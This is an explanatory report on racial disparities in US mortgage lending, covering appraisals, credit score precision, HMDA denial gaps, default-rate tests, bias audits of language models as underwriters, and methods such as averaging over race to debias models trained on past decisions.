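Whether human appraisers also mark homes down because of race is more contentious, and much of the disagreement is about what to compare an appraisal with. One option is the contract price, which the buyer has agreed to pay. If appraisals fall below it more often in Black neighbourhoods, appraisers may be undervaluing homes there, or buyers may have overpaid. Appraisers also know the contract price and tend to confirm it. Fannie Mae researchers, whose work Teikari and colleagues describe, estimated that knowing the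 price led appraisers to value an additional 23% of properties at or above it. If appraisers confirm prices less readily in Black neighbourhoods, the gap in low appraisals could be due as much to generous appraisals elsewhere as to harsh ones there.

The alternative is to compare the appraisal with a computer's valuation, which doesn't depend on one person's impression of the owner. Neal and colleagues see this as a way to take an appraiser's prejudice out of the process, though they mention that the computer's valuation may be least accurate in the neighbourhoods in question. Both the contract price and the computer's valuation are also based on what buyers pay. Comparing an appraisal with either one can show that the appraiser departed from the market. But if buyers pay $40,000 less for the same house because of who lives next door, the contract price, the computer's valuation and an honest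 appraisal will all reflect the lower figure.

### Income and debts

The labour market probably affects the debt-to-income ratio much more than redlining does. Gillis cites an estimate by Fryer, Pager and Spenkuch that differential treatment accounts for at least a third of the wage gap between Black and white workers. Incarceration lowers both incomes and credit scores, so unequal rates of imprisonment affect two of the figures lenders use. On the debt side, payday lenders, who make small loans at very high interest, have often targeted minority borrowers. Student loans also contribute, according to So and colleagues, because Black families have less wealth to pay for college and borrow more.

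The effect of redlining looks small by comparison. Our buyer earns $7,500 a month and has a ratio of 40%. Even if the full 4.3% loss of income found among the children of the 1940s had passed to this buyer, restoring it would raise the buyer's income to about $7,840 and lower the ratio to 38%.

Most of this is biased-world, but Gillis points out that a lender's definition of income can also be unfair. A lender that ignores earnings from a second, irregular job will understate the income of people who depend on such jobs. The housing payment can contain an error too, because it includes property tax. Derenoncourt and colleagues mention evidence from Avenancio-León and Howard that local assessors still overvalue Black-owned homes for tax. A lender could then use too low a value for a house in the loan-to-value ratio and too high a tax bill for the same house in the debt-to-income ratio.

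### Credit records

Credit scores are worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones when the borrowers are Black, Hispanic or poor. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested VantageScore 3.0, a competitor of FICO's score, using the credit reports of 50 million anonymised consumers. They matched the reports to property records and to a marketing database with information on race and income.

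Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, but many had other debts, such as car loans, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether they kept up with payments on those debts. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was a good predictor of default on the mortgage.

One measure of how well a score works is the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen borrower who later defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Random guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect score would achieve 100%. This probability was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

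A noisy score is different from a score that is too low, and it does its harm in a less obvious way. A sensible lender who knows that a score is unreliable will give it less weight and lean more on the average for similar applicants. With one score and bell-shaped distributions, the right weight is

V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true risk among applicants and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose V and N are equal for white applicants, so that the weight is one half. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. That makes N about 4.8 times as large and reduces the weight to 0.17. An applicant who scores 60 points above average would get credit for 30 points in the first case and about 10 in the second. Strong applicants end up looking ordinary. So do weak ones, who may gain from it, but if the lender's cutoff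 is above the average, it will turn away nearly everyone in the group with the noisy scores.

The figure of 2.2 comes from Blattner and Nelson's model of a mortgage lender. They fitted it using the fact that banks lend more freely just before an examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, so some people get mortgages that the same bank would have refused them a few months earlier. If the bank judges applicants well, these borderline borrowers should default much more often than its average borrower, and similar default rates would indicate poor judgement. According to the model, making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's would close up to half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the additional approvals would go to people whom lenders now reject even though lending to them already makes economic sense.

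Fannie Mae's software doesn't use outside scores to assess risk, but its estimates are probably also less precise for minority applicants, because it uses the same kind of credit file. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from hundreds of items in such files, and even trained a separate model for each group, but the gap in precision hardly changed. The problem is mostly in the files, and differences in what they contain explain about half of the gap. Minority applicants more often have thin files, with few loans or few years of history, and their past defaults and mix of accounts also differ.

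A thin credit file can perpetuate itself, because someone who can't get credit this year has less of a record next year, which makes the next lender cautious as well. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", and it is the most plausible route from past exclusion to today's credit records. They didn't trace it back to redlining, though, and there are reasons to doubt that redlining is the main cause. A credit file covers one person's borrowing, so events in the 1950s can affect it only through that person's family or neighbourhood. Scores are also less precise for low-income applicants as a group, so poverty alone may produce the problem. Recent immigrants have short US credit histories for reasons unrelated to American housing policy.

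Subprime lending, the sale of expensive and risky loans to people with weak credit, is a more recent cause. So and colleagues argue that lenders could aim these loans at Black neighbourhoods in the 2000s because redlining had helped keep those neighbourhoods segregated. If they are right, redlining led indirectly to many of the foreclosures after 2008. A foreclosure normally drops off a credit report after seven years, so by 2026 those foreclosures no longer count against anyone, but the equity the families lost is still missing from their savings.

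### Location

An address reflects all of these influences: what nearby houses have sold for, what the neighbours earn, and which lenders were active there in 2005. That is why location is a well-known proxy for race, and it can easily enter a model that leaves race out. The model that So and colleagues trained on HMDA data, for example, excluded each applicant's race but included the minority share of the census tract. Ordinary financial inputs carry much of the same information as location. Using the Boston Fed's data on mortgage applications, Gillis found that she could predict applicants' race better from the standard inputs than from their zip codes.

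An address is an unreliable record of what happened to a particular family. Nearly all the children in the study of HOLC boundaries had moved away by the 1970s. An immigrant who buys in an old D area today is subject to the neighbourhood's prices but has inherited no loss from redlining. A Black family whose grandparents were refused a mortgage may now live in a suburb built in 1995, and their address would not show the refusal.

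The type of bias in location data depends on how the lender uses it. Location may accurately forecast local house prices, in which case it is a biased-world input. When a lender uses it to judge the borrower's own reliability, the problem is closer to biased measurement. Gillis gives the example of a lender who uses education as a proxy for ability. If minority students are less likely to go to college than other students of equal ability, education will understate their ability. An address can similarly understate a reliable borrower's prospects.

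### Why data often can't separate the two kinds of bias

Every input can suffer from both:

| Input | Accurate, but shaped by discrimination | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Down payment | The family had little to pass on | The borrower has savings but can't document them |
| Property value | Buyers pay less in Black neighbourhoods | The appraiser undervalues the house |
| Income | An employer pays the borrower less | The lender leaves out irregular earnings |
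| Debts | The borrower had to take out student loans | The credit report lists a debt already repaid |
| Credit record | The borrower missed payments after losing a job, with no family savings to fall back on | Years of rent paid on time are missing |
| Location | Decades of low investment have held down local prices | The lender treats the address as a sign of the borrower's character |

The down payment, income and debts belong mainly in the middle column. The credit record fits the right-hand column better than the others do, and the property value could go in either column.

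Measurement error and a real difference between groups can look identical in a dataset. Gillis argues that we can find out whether an input is correlated with race but often not why. If homes in Black neighbourhoods appraise for 5% less than similar homes elsewhere, the appraisers may be wrong, buyers may really pay 5% less, or the homes may need repairs that the data don't record. Blattner and Nelson had the same difficulty. The half of the precision gap that they could not explain by the contents of credit files was concentrated among people with no history of default. Lenders may report defaults less consistently for some groups, which would be a measurement error, or default may really be harder to predict for people with less secure lives. Blattner and Nelson think both could play a part.

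Repayment records offer a useful test of whether an input makes a group look riskier than it is. If it does, the group should default less often than others with the same figures. A 2007 Federal Reserve study, which Gillis cites, found this pattern for recent immigrants, whose credit scores were lower than their repayment records implied. If the input is accurate, the group should default about as often as predicted, even if an unjust history shaped the input.

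The test can miss two errors that cancel out. Some borrowers' files might omit both ten years of rent paid on time and the fact that these borrowers have no relatives who could cover a missed payment. The first omission makes the borrowers look riskier than they are, and the second makes them look safer. If the two omissions matter about equally, the borrowers will default about as often as the score predicts, and the test will detect neither omission.

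## How much of today's lending gap comes from those figures

Adjusting inputs can narrow the lending gap only where the inputs cause it. If lenders turn down more Black applicants because those applicants have lower credit scores or smaller down payments, a model that uses adjusted figures could decide differently. But if a lender approves a white applicant and turns down a Black applicant with an identical file, adjusting both files in the same way would not address the reason for the difference.

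### Denials and interest rates in the newest data

In 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants for home-purchase mortgages, compared with 21.0% of Hispanic, 12.1% of white and 10.1% of Asian applicants. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) calculates these rates from HMDA data on first mortgages for homes the buyers planned to live in. *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (NCLC, 2025) has a longer series that starts in 2004 and includes home improvement loans. In that series, the Black denial rate has ranged from 22% to 49% but has always been between 1.7 and 2.1 times the white rate.

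The 2025 loan application records, from about 4,768 lenders, were public by April 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *2025 HMDA modified loan application register data published*, 2026). *Mortgage Denial Rates Largely Decline in 2025* (Clark, 2026) reports that denial rates fell for most kinds of mortgage that year but rose slightly for FHA home-purchase loans, which Black applicants seek more often than white applicants do.

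Denial rates don't count people who drop out before the lender decides. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) studied over 37 million applications and found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have an incomplete application. The mortgage data company iEmergent found that in the 2025 data, about 40% of white borrowers' applications and more than 50% of Black borrowers' ended without a loan.

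The gap in interest rates is small and has recently reversed. In 2022 the median rate was 5.12% for Black and Hispanic borrowers and 4.99% for white borrowers, but in 2024 the medians were 6.50% and 6.62%, respectively. These medians mix different kinds of loan and leave out fees and mortgage insurance, so Black borrowers may not be paying less overall.

### Comparing applicants with the same figures

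To find out how much of the denial gap comes from the inputs, researchers compare applicants with similar inputs and measure the gap that remains. The best data for this are the confidential HMDA files, which include credit scores. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses them to study nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate loans. All had gone through underwriting software from the FHA, Fannie Mae or its counterpart, Freddie Mac.

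Lenders denied about 18% of the Black applicants and 8% of the white applicants, a gap of 9 points before rounding. Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, and their incomes were lower too. The software can't use race or location, yet the gap would still have been about 9 points if lenders had followed its recommendations.

But lenders often depart from the recommendations. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points for Black applicants and 3.1 points for Hispanic applicants. When Bhutta and colleagues also controlled for credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio, income, loan amount, county, month and lender, the gaps fell to 2 points and 1 point. A well-known study of Boston in the early 1990s, with similarly detailed files, had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for the two groups.

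Even the last 2 points may not all be discrimination, because HMDA data omit some things that underwriters consider, such as savings. Among applicants with the same HMDA figures, the software recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often. Since the software can't use race, those applicants must have been weaker on something missing from the data. Bhutta and colleagues also found that, among the 100 largest lenders, those that were stricter with white applicants tended to have larger unexplained gaps, and the most lenient had almost none. We would expect that pattern if strict lenders apply tough rules on savings or paperwork to everyone and minority applicants meet them less often.

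This explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software made nearly the same recommendations for them as for similar white applicants. Their gaps would have to come from something the software doesn't use, such as paperwork. Lenders did often attribute the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. But a loan officer can help an applicant complete the file, and Bhutta and colleagues cite research in which minority applicants completed more applications when they had a minority loan officer. Unequal help could therefore produce a gap that looks like a difference in paperwork.

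The public data have no credit scores, and there the unexplained gap looks much larger:

| Data | What the researchers held equal | Black–white denial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bhutta and colleagues, 2018–19 | Nothing | 9 points |
| | The software's recommendation | 4.3 points |
| | Recommendation, credit score, both ratios, income, lender and others | 2 points |
| García and Garriga, 2024 | Nothing | 14.6 points |
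| | Income and loan amount | 12.3 points |
| | Income, loan amount, loan type and debt-to-income ratio | About 11 points |
| | Income, loan amount, loan type and lender | 7.8 points |

The 7.8-point gap doesn't show that discrimination has quadrupled since 2019. García and Garriga estimate that the factors missing from the public data would need to be only 37% as important as the factors included to account for the whole gap. They think credit scores could plausibly matter that much, and the results with confidential data suggest they are right.

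Their estimates also show that the gap depends partly on where people apply. Among applicants with similar incomes, loan amounts and loan types, the gap is 13.9 points across all lenders but 7.8 points among those applying to the same lender, because Black applicants more often go to lenders with high denial rates. Normalising an applicant's down payment would not change which lender they chose. However, some of these lenders may deny more applications because they attract more people with weak credit, which the public data can't show.

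In the confidential data, differences in applicants' figures account for at most 7 of the 9 points. Removing the effects of redlining would close less of the gap than that, because the figures also differ for many other reasons. The reduction would depend partly on which inputs most affect lenders' decisions. Lenders gave the debt-to-income ratio as the main reason for about 35% of denials, credit history for 29%, collateral for 10% and insufficient cash for 5%. Credit history was the main reason for 37% of denials of Black applicants. Redlining probably affected down payments more directly than credit records. The down payment may determine fewer decisions than the credit record does, although a larger one can make up for weak credit.

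An adjustment also matters more for some applicants than for others. García and Garriga found that denial rates stay around 8 to 10% for debt-to-income ratios from 20% to 50%, then jump by 15 to 17 points at 50%. Restoring the income that redlining may have cost our buyer's family would lower the buyer's ratio from 40% to 38%, which would hardly affect the decision. The same two-point drop could change the decision for a buyer at 51%.

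### Prices for borrowers with the same risk

In *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues separated prices from risk by using the fact that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee loans against default and charge for that risk according to a fee grid. If two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pay different interest rates, default risk can't justify the difference, because the lender doesn't bear it.

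Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points would cost our buyer about $209 a year on a $264,000 loan. The researchers put the total cost to these borrowers at $765 million a year. Bhutta and colleagues found smaller gaps in 2018 and 2019, of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $26 and $53 a year on the same loan.

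Differences in inputs can cost borrowers far more. For example, a credit score of 690 instead of 770 adds $2,640 to the upfront fee on our buyer's loan. If past discrimination lowered the score, it also raised the fee, but neither study counts this as a racial gap because both compare borrowers with similar scores.

The studies disagree more about denials. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of the pricing study, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers calculated that discrimination by loan officers kept between 0.74 and 1.3 million applicants from getting a loan from 2009 to 2015. Bhutta and colleagues object that the denial estimates don't control for credit scores, so the minority and white applicants may not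 have been comparable.

Automation seems to narrow the gap in approvals. In *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Hurtado and Sakong found gaps in access to credit even between applicants with the same bank and loan officer. These gaps were smaller where lenders used automated underwriting. Gaps in the cost of credit were close to zero overall, but slightly larger with automation.

### What controlling for an input assumes

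When researchers control for an input, they leave out any effect past discrimination had on it. A study that controls for savings compares our buyer, who has $36,000, with white buyers who also have $36,000. If the lender treats them alike, the study finds no gap, even though redlining may have cost our buyer $24,000.

Bhutta and colleagues set out to measure disparate treatment by lenders, and they say that the differences in applicants' risk come at least partly from discrimination elsewhere and from the lasting effects of past discrimination. A gap is "explained" if the lender's criteria account for it, but it may still be unfair.

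The choice of controls also changes the answer. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the Black–white denial gap with several sets of controls and several statistical models, and the largest estimate was more than six times the smallest. More controls generally meant a smaller gap, but the smallest estimate isn't necessarily the best. If a lender refuses every application from one county with a large Black population, controlling for county removes the redlining from the estimate, because it compares only applicants within the same county. But if we leave out credit scores, we may blame race for denials that resulted from the scores.

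To choose the controls, a researcher therefore has to decide which inputs a lender may fairly use, the same question people disagree on in the debate over normalising.

### Default rates among approved borrowers

Repayment records don't avoid this problem. In the matched data that Elzayn and colleagues used, 8.3% of Black borrowers defaulted within two years, compared with 5.5% of Hispanic, 2.3% of white and 1.8% of Asian borrowers. One might expect approved Black borrowers to default less often if lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, but their higher default rate doesn't show that lenders are too lenient with them.

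But average default rates can differ even when a lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. Here is their numerical example, rewritten for two groups of 12 applicants:

| Chance of default | Group A | Group B | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 people | 2 people | Approve all |
| One in three | 8 people | 6 people | Approve half, at random |
| Two in three | Nobody | 4 people | Deny all |

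The lender approves eight people in group A and five in group B. On average, one in six of the approved borrowers in group A will default, compared with one in five in group B. The cutoff was the same for both groups, but group B has the higher default rate because a larger share of its approved borrowers were close to the cutoff.

Equal default rates can mislead too. Suppose the lender approved only two of the six people in group B with a one-in-three chance of default, while still approving half of those in group A. It would be treating group B more harshly, but the default rate among group B's approved borrowers would also be one in six.

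A better test looks only at applicants at the approval cutoff. Elzayn and colleagues searched for people who had sent nearly identical applications to different lenders and received both an approval and a denial. HMDA data don't identify applicants, so they used an algorithm to group closely matching applications. They estimate that more than 92% of the groups each came from one person. Among these borderline applicants, Black and Hispanic borrowers still defaulted more often than white borrowers, which is hard to reconcile with lenders holding them to a higher standard.

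It doesn't rule out unfair treatment, though, because lenders may underestimate the risk of lending to some Black applicants while treating others unfairly. Default is also a poor measure of what a lender earns, since government guarantees cover much of the loss and some groups pay off their loans sooner than others.

Evidence from people who applied to several lenders also points the other way. Among those who got a loan and repaid it, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved. Among those who defaulted, about 15% of both groups had been approved every time. So lenders were more likely to turn away a Black applicant who would have repaid than a white one. But this can't prove a double standard either, because a single cutoff can produce the same pattern. In the example above, it turns away 45% of the people in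 group B who would have repaid and 29% of those in group A.

The most important finding for normalising is that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at every credit score. Elzayn and colleagues also trained a model on a much larger set of inputs, without race, and it too underestimated Black borrowers' risk. If the inputs made Black applicants look riskier than they were on average, we would expect the model to overestimate their risk.

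Noisy credit scores may still lead lenders to misjudge many individual Black applicants, and a lack of family savings may cause some of the extra defaults. But if a lender adjusts Black applicants' figures in their favour, its model will probably underestimate their risk even more than it already does. The case for adjusting most inputs therefore has to rest on justice rather than accuracy.

### Language models as underwriters

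Researchers can test a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, as an underwriter by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's apparent race. The financial inputs are identical, so normalising them couldn't close any gap that appears.

In an early experiment of this kind, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), researchers varied race and credit scores in real applications and asked a large language model for a decision and an interest rate. The model recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially those with low credit scores. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions almost eliminated the gap in approvals. Their follow-up, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), found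 similar gaps in several generations of models, including when a name or location suggested the applicant's race. Simple instructions again reduced the gaps.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested language models on 1,500 pairs of loan applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved just one of the two applications in only 22 pairs, and those approvals were split almost evenly between Black and white names. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, two other open models, also treated the groups alike. Manipulating Gemma's internal calculations or its instructions could still produce large racial gaps.

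In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the applicant's neighbourhood instead of the name. They copied 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large minority populations. Each copy kept the same income, loan and ratios but used neighbourhood figures from a mostly white area in the same city with a similar income level. Four small open models then evaluated both versions.

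Llama-3.1-8B, which had treated Black and white names alike, denied the minority-area version 12 percentage points more often on average. For Hispanic areas in New York, it denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted for finance and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B had almost no gap, but its reasons for denial differed between the two versions. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the applications contained no credit information.

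Instructions were much less reliable here than in the earlier experiments. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 12 points to 5.6 but slightly increased Qwen's. An instruction to act as a fair-lending examiner raised Llama's gap to 14.1 points.

Several differences could explain why Llama passed one test and failed the other. The applications in the names test included credit scores, which gave the model better grounds for a decision. The neighbourhood test stated the minority share of the population outright, which is a much stronger cue than a name. Agarwal and colleagues used a prompt format that the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Neither 2026 study tested a large commercial model, so they are weak evidence about the systems a lender would probably choose today.

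Language models also tend to be worse than conventional models at predicting credit risk from data already in a table. Tripathy and Buckmann cite proposals to have a language model extract information from documents for a conventional model to use. If the language model understated some applicants' income, the conventional model would receive a biased-measurement input, which the lender could correct by checking the figure against the original documents.

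## Leaving out or averaging over race and location

US lenders already leave race out of their models. Even if they left out location too, a model trained on past approvals could still learn from decisions in which loan officers turned applicants down because of their race, and the remaining inputs could carry much of that bias into new decisions.

### Why a model without race can still be biased

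Suppose loan officers denied 10% of white applicants with a certain income, credit score and down payment, but 30% of Black applicants with the same figures. Black people make up 20% of all applicants. Among applicants with these figures, they make up 80% in one county and 10% in another. A model that includes race can learn the 10% and 30% rates. A model without race can only learn how often the officers denied such applicants in each county:

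- Mostly Black county: (0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 26%
- Mostly white county: (0.1 × 30%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 12%

The officers in this example ignored the county, but the model now uses it to deny people, including white applicants in the mostly Black county. Fitting the officers' decisions as closely as the inputs allow is enough to cause this, even if the model never infers anyone's race.

Deleting race works if nothing else in the data is related to it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a 2025 work, simulates a bank whose past decisions were biased but whose remaining input was not. Leaving out group membership made acceptance rates equal, because the model could not reproduce the difference between the groups. Mortgage inputs don't meet that condition, since credit scores, incomes and down payments all differ by race.

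A lender could also delete the county, but removing one proxy at a time can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives an artificial example in which two variables together carry information about the applicant's group. Deleting one of them and retraining the model raised the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

### Pope and Sydnor's averaging method

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose using the prohibited variable in training and then neutralising it. For a lender, the method has three steps:

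1. Train the model on all the inputs, including race.
2. For each new applicant, disregard the person's actual race. Calculate one prediction as if the applicant were Black and another as if the applicant were white, keeping everything else the same.
3. Average the predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the whole population.

If m(x, g) is the full model's prediction for someone with inputs x in group g, and the population has N people in groups g₁ to g_N, the new prediction is:

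(1/N) × [m(x, g₁) + m(x, g₂) + … + m(x, g_N)]

In the example above, this comes to (0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 14% in both counties. The model without race averaged the same two rates but weighted them by each county's racial make-up. Using the same weights everywhere removes the penalty for living in the mostly Black county.

The method keeps the information the county provides about applicants of both races. If house prices were falling in the mostly Black county and officers denied both groups 5 percentage points more often there, the predictions would be 19% and 14%. Deleting the county would lose that information. Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. They argue that it removes proxy effects and predicts better than a model without the contentious variables.

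The 14% is still higher than the 10% that white applicants faced, because averaging spreads the effect of the bias over everyone. This needn't matter if the lender uses the predictions only to rank applicants. A lender that needs realistic probabilities can scale the predictions down.

A bigger problem arises if the officers were biased only in certain cases. Suppose they treated the races alike when the down payment was large, but when it was small, their denial rate was 20 points higher for Black applicants. Averaging would then add 0.2 × 20 = 4 points to the predicted denial rate of everyone with a small down payment. Applicants with the same figures would get the same prediction regardless of race, but the model would still exaggerate the importance of the down payment, which would hurt Black applicants more often. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) finds that a form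 of averaging is the most accurate correction when the discrimination is direct and additive, meaning that it adds the same penalty whatever the applicant's other figures.

Comparing models with and without race can also reveal proxies. If adding race to a simple regression changes the coefficient on location (the weight location gets in the prediction), location had been standing in for race. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission used this logic in 2007 to check whether credit-based scores in car insurance were proxies for race, and suggests that insurers could use it to meet New York's rules on proxies.

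*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the weights in the averaging formula are usually the groups' shares of the population but could be another distribution that society considers justified. In the first example, equal weights would give 20% instead of 14%. If the bias added 20 points to every file, every prediction would rise by 6 points and the ranking would stay the same. But if the bias varied from file to file, the choice of weights could change who gets a loan.

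*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes a newer rule with weights that vary. In the paper's example, the price moves towards the higher-risk group's price, and eventually beyond it, as a customer's own behaviour becomes riskier. A mortgage version might therefore treat applicants with weak files more harshly than simple averaging would.

### Artificial bias in two million applications

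These methods are hard to test on real decisions because nobody knows what unbiased loan officers would have decided. So in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024), an economist at a federal bank regulator, added bias to real data and checked how much of it each method removed. The data were 2,067,993 applications from the 2018 HMDA data, all for conventional 30-year loans to buy a home. Hispanic applicants made up 7.2% of the sample. Lenders had denied 9.5% of them and 6.2% of the other applicants.

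Tenev then doubled the denial rate for Hispanic applicants to about 19% by changing roughly 14,000 randomly chosen approvals in that group to denials. Tenev trained XGBoost, a widely used algorithm that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the altered data and tested it on the rest. The inputs included credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio, income, property value, state and county.

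Besides leaving ethnicity out and averaging over it, Tenev tried two other methods:

- **Taking the better prediction.** The lender calculates predictions as if the applicant were Hispanic and as if the applicant were not, then uses the more favourable one. In the example with denial rates of 10% and 30%, everyone would get 10%.
- **A fairness penalty.** During training, the algorithm tries to fit the past decisions while also weakening the association between its predictions and ethnicity. The modeller has to choose how much weight to give the second goal.

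Each model denied about 7.2% of applicants overall, to match the altered data:

| | Hispanic applicants denied | Other applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered decisions used for training | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Leaving out ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Averaging over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Taking the better prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Fairness penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% |

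Leaving out ethnicity therefore removed only 2 of the roughly 10 points that Tenev had added. The artificial denials were random among Hispanic applicants, so they did not depend on any other input. Without ethnicity, the model could reproduce them only because inputs such as county and income are related to ethnicity.

The problem would hardly have shown up in the usual measure of accuracy. Given one applicant whom lenders had denied and one they had approved, the model without ethnicity ranked the denied applicant as riskier 78.4% of the time, and the averaging model did so 78.5% of the time. Hispanic applicants were a small part of the sample, so a model could treat them much worse and still rank applicants about equally well overall.

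The fairness penalty came closest to the original Hispanic denial rate, but partly by denying the wrong people. It scored only 70.4% on the same measure. It identified the fewest applicants whom lenders had denied, and it rejected more non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved. Tenev set the penalty's weight at 0.2, a somewhat arbitrary choice, and a real lender would have no original decisions to help it choose a better one.

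Averaging left a rate of 13.5%, but that doesn't mean 4 points of the artificial bias remained. One reason is that the cutoff made every model deny as many people as were denied in the altered data, which had more denials than the original data. A model that denied fewer Hispanic applicants therefore had to deny more of the others. A lender that suspected its officers had denied too many people could loosen the cutoff.

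The other reason is that a model with a cutoff can widen a gap even without biased data. Suppose lenders deny 60% of the weakest files and 3% of the rest, because they also consider factors missing from the data. If 12% of Hispanic applicants and 6% of the others have the weakest files, lenders will deny about 10% of Hispanic applicants and 6% of the others. A model that denies everyone with the weakest files and nobody else will turn down about as many people overall, but its rates will be 12% and 6%. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts a study of 2019 HMDA data in which models trained on past decisions increased racial bias, and attributes the increase to optimizing the models for predictive accuracy.

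Taking the better prediction was meant to help with a weakness in averaging. When a group is small, the average is almost the same as the majority's prediction, even where that prediction fits the minority poorly. Among applicants in the original data with debt-to-income ratios above 80%, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic applicants and 80% of others. Weighting the two rates by group size gives an average of 79.6%, while the better prediction is 75%.

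The advantage disappeared in this experiment because the artificial bias was so large. The non-Hispanic prediction was better for 97% of Hispanic applicants. It also had about 93% of the weight in the average, so the two methods gave nearly identical results. When Tenev trained the model on the original decisions, the Hispanic prediction was better for 18% of Hispanic applicants. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so differences this small between methods could be due to chance.

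### Artificial redlining in the same applications

For a second test, Tenev made the denials depend on the neighbourhood. Starting with the census tracts with the largest Hispanic share, Tenev changed approvals to denials until there were as many artificial denials as before. Non-Hispanic applicants in those tracts lost their approvals too, but proportionally far fewer did.

Leaving out ethnicity failed again, even though the models' only location input was the applicant's county, a much larger area than a tract. This time, taking the better of the predictions across ethnicities also failed, leaving in place two-thirds of the artificial denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants.

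This happened because ethnicity made little difference within a redlined area. If lenders there deny 60% of applicants with a certain file, whatever their ethnicity, both predictions are 60%, so choosing the better one doesn't help. Averaging over ethnicity alone also gives 60%. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* states the general rule that averaging over group membership gives the same result as leaving it out if membership makes no difference to the outcome once the other inputs are known.

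Tenev therefore averaged over county as well as ethnicity. Suppose 5% of applicants live in redlined counties, and lenders deny 60% of applicants with a certain file there and 10% elsewhere. The predicted chance of denial for anyone with that file is then (0.05 × 60%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 12.5%, wherever the house is. In the test, this method predicted low denial rates for people whose approvals Tenev had changed to denials, and it still identified a reasonable share of the real denials. The fairness penalty also predicted approval for most of the applicants whom lenders had originally approved, but it was worse at identifying the real denials.

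Averaging over county prevents the model from using county information to predict risk. If house prices are falling in one county, the model's predictions for applicants there won't reflect the added risk. Using each applicant's best prediction across all counties isn't practical either, because almost every applicant would qualify in the most favourable county.

The right correction therefore depends on how the bias worked. Tenev knew whether the artificial denials followed ethnicity or neighbourhood, but a lender with twenty years of old decisions usually won't know. Some officers may have reacted to names, others to neighbourhoods, and others to both. A lender could average over every suspect variable to be safe, but each variable it averages over removes information from the prediction. If it averaged over the down payment, a buyer putting down 3% would get the same prediction as an otherwise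 identical buyer putting down 40%.

A perfect result in these tests would only recover lenders' original decisions. Those decisions may have contained real bias, which Tenev did not try to measure. They also reflect applicants' actual finances, and Tenev treats unequal credit scores, savings and incomes as a separate problem that may need policies other than changes to a model. In our example, the buyer with $36,000 to put down would still have a loan-to-value ratio of 88% after the model averaged over race and county. Tests that rewrite the inputs, such as the one on 2022 applications from Wisconsin in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), address those financial inequalities.

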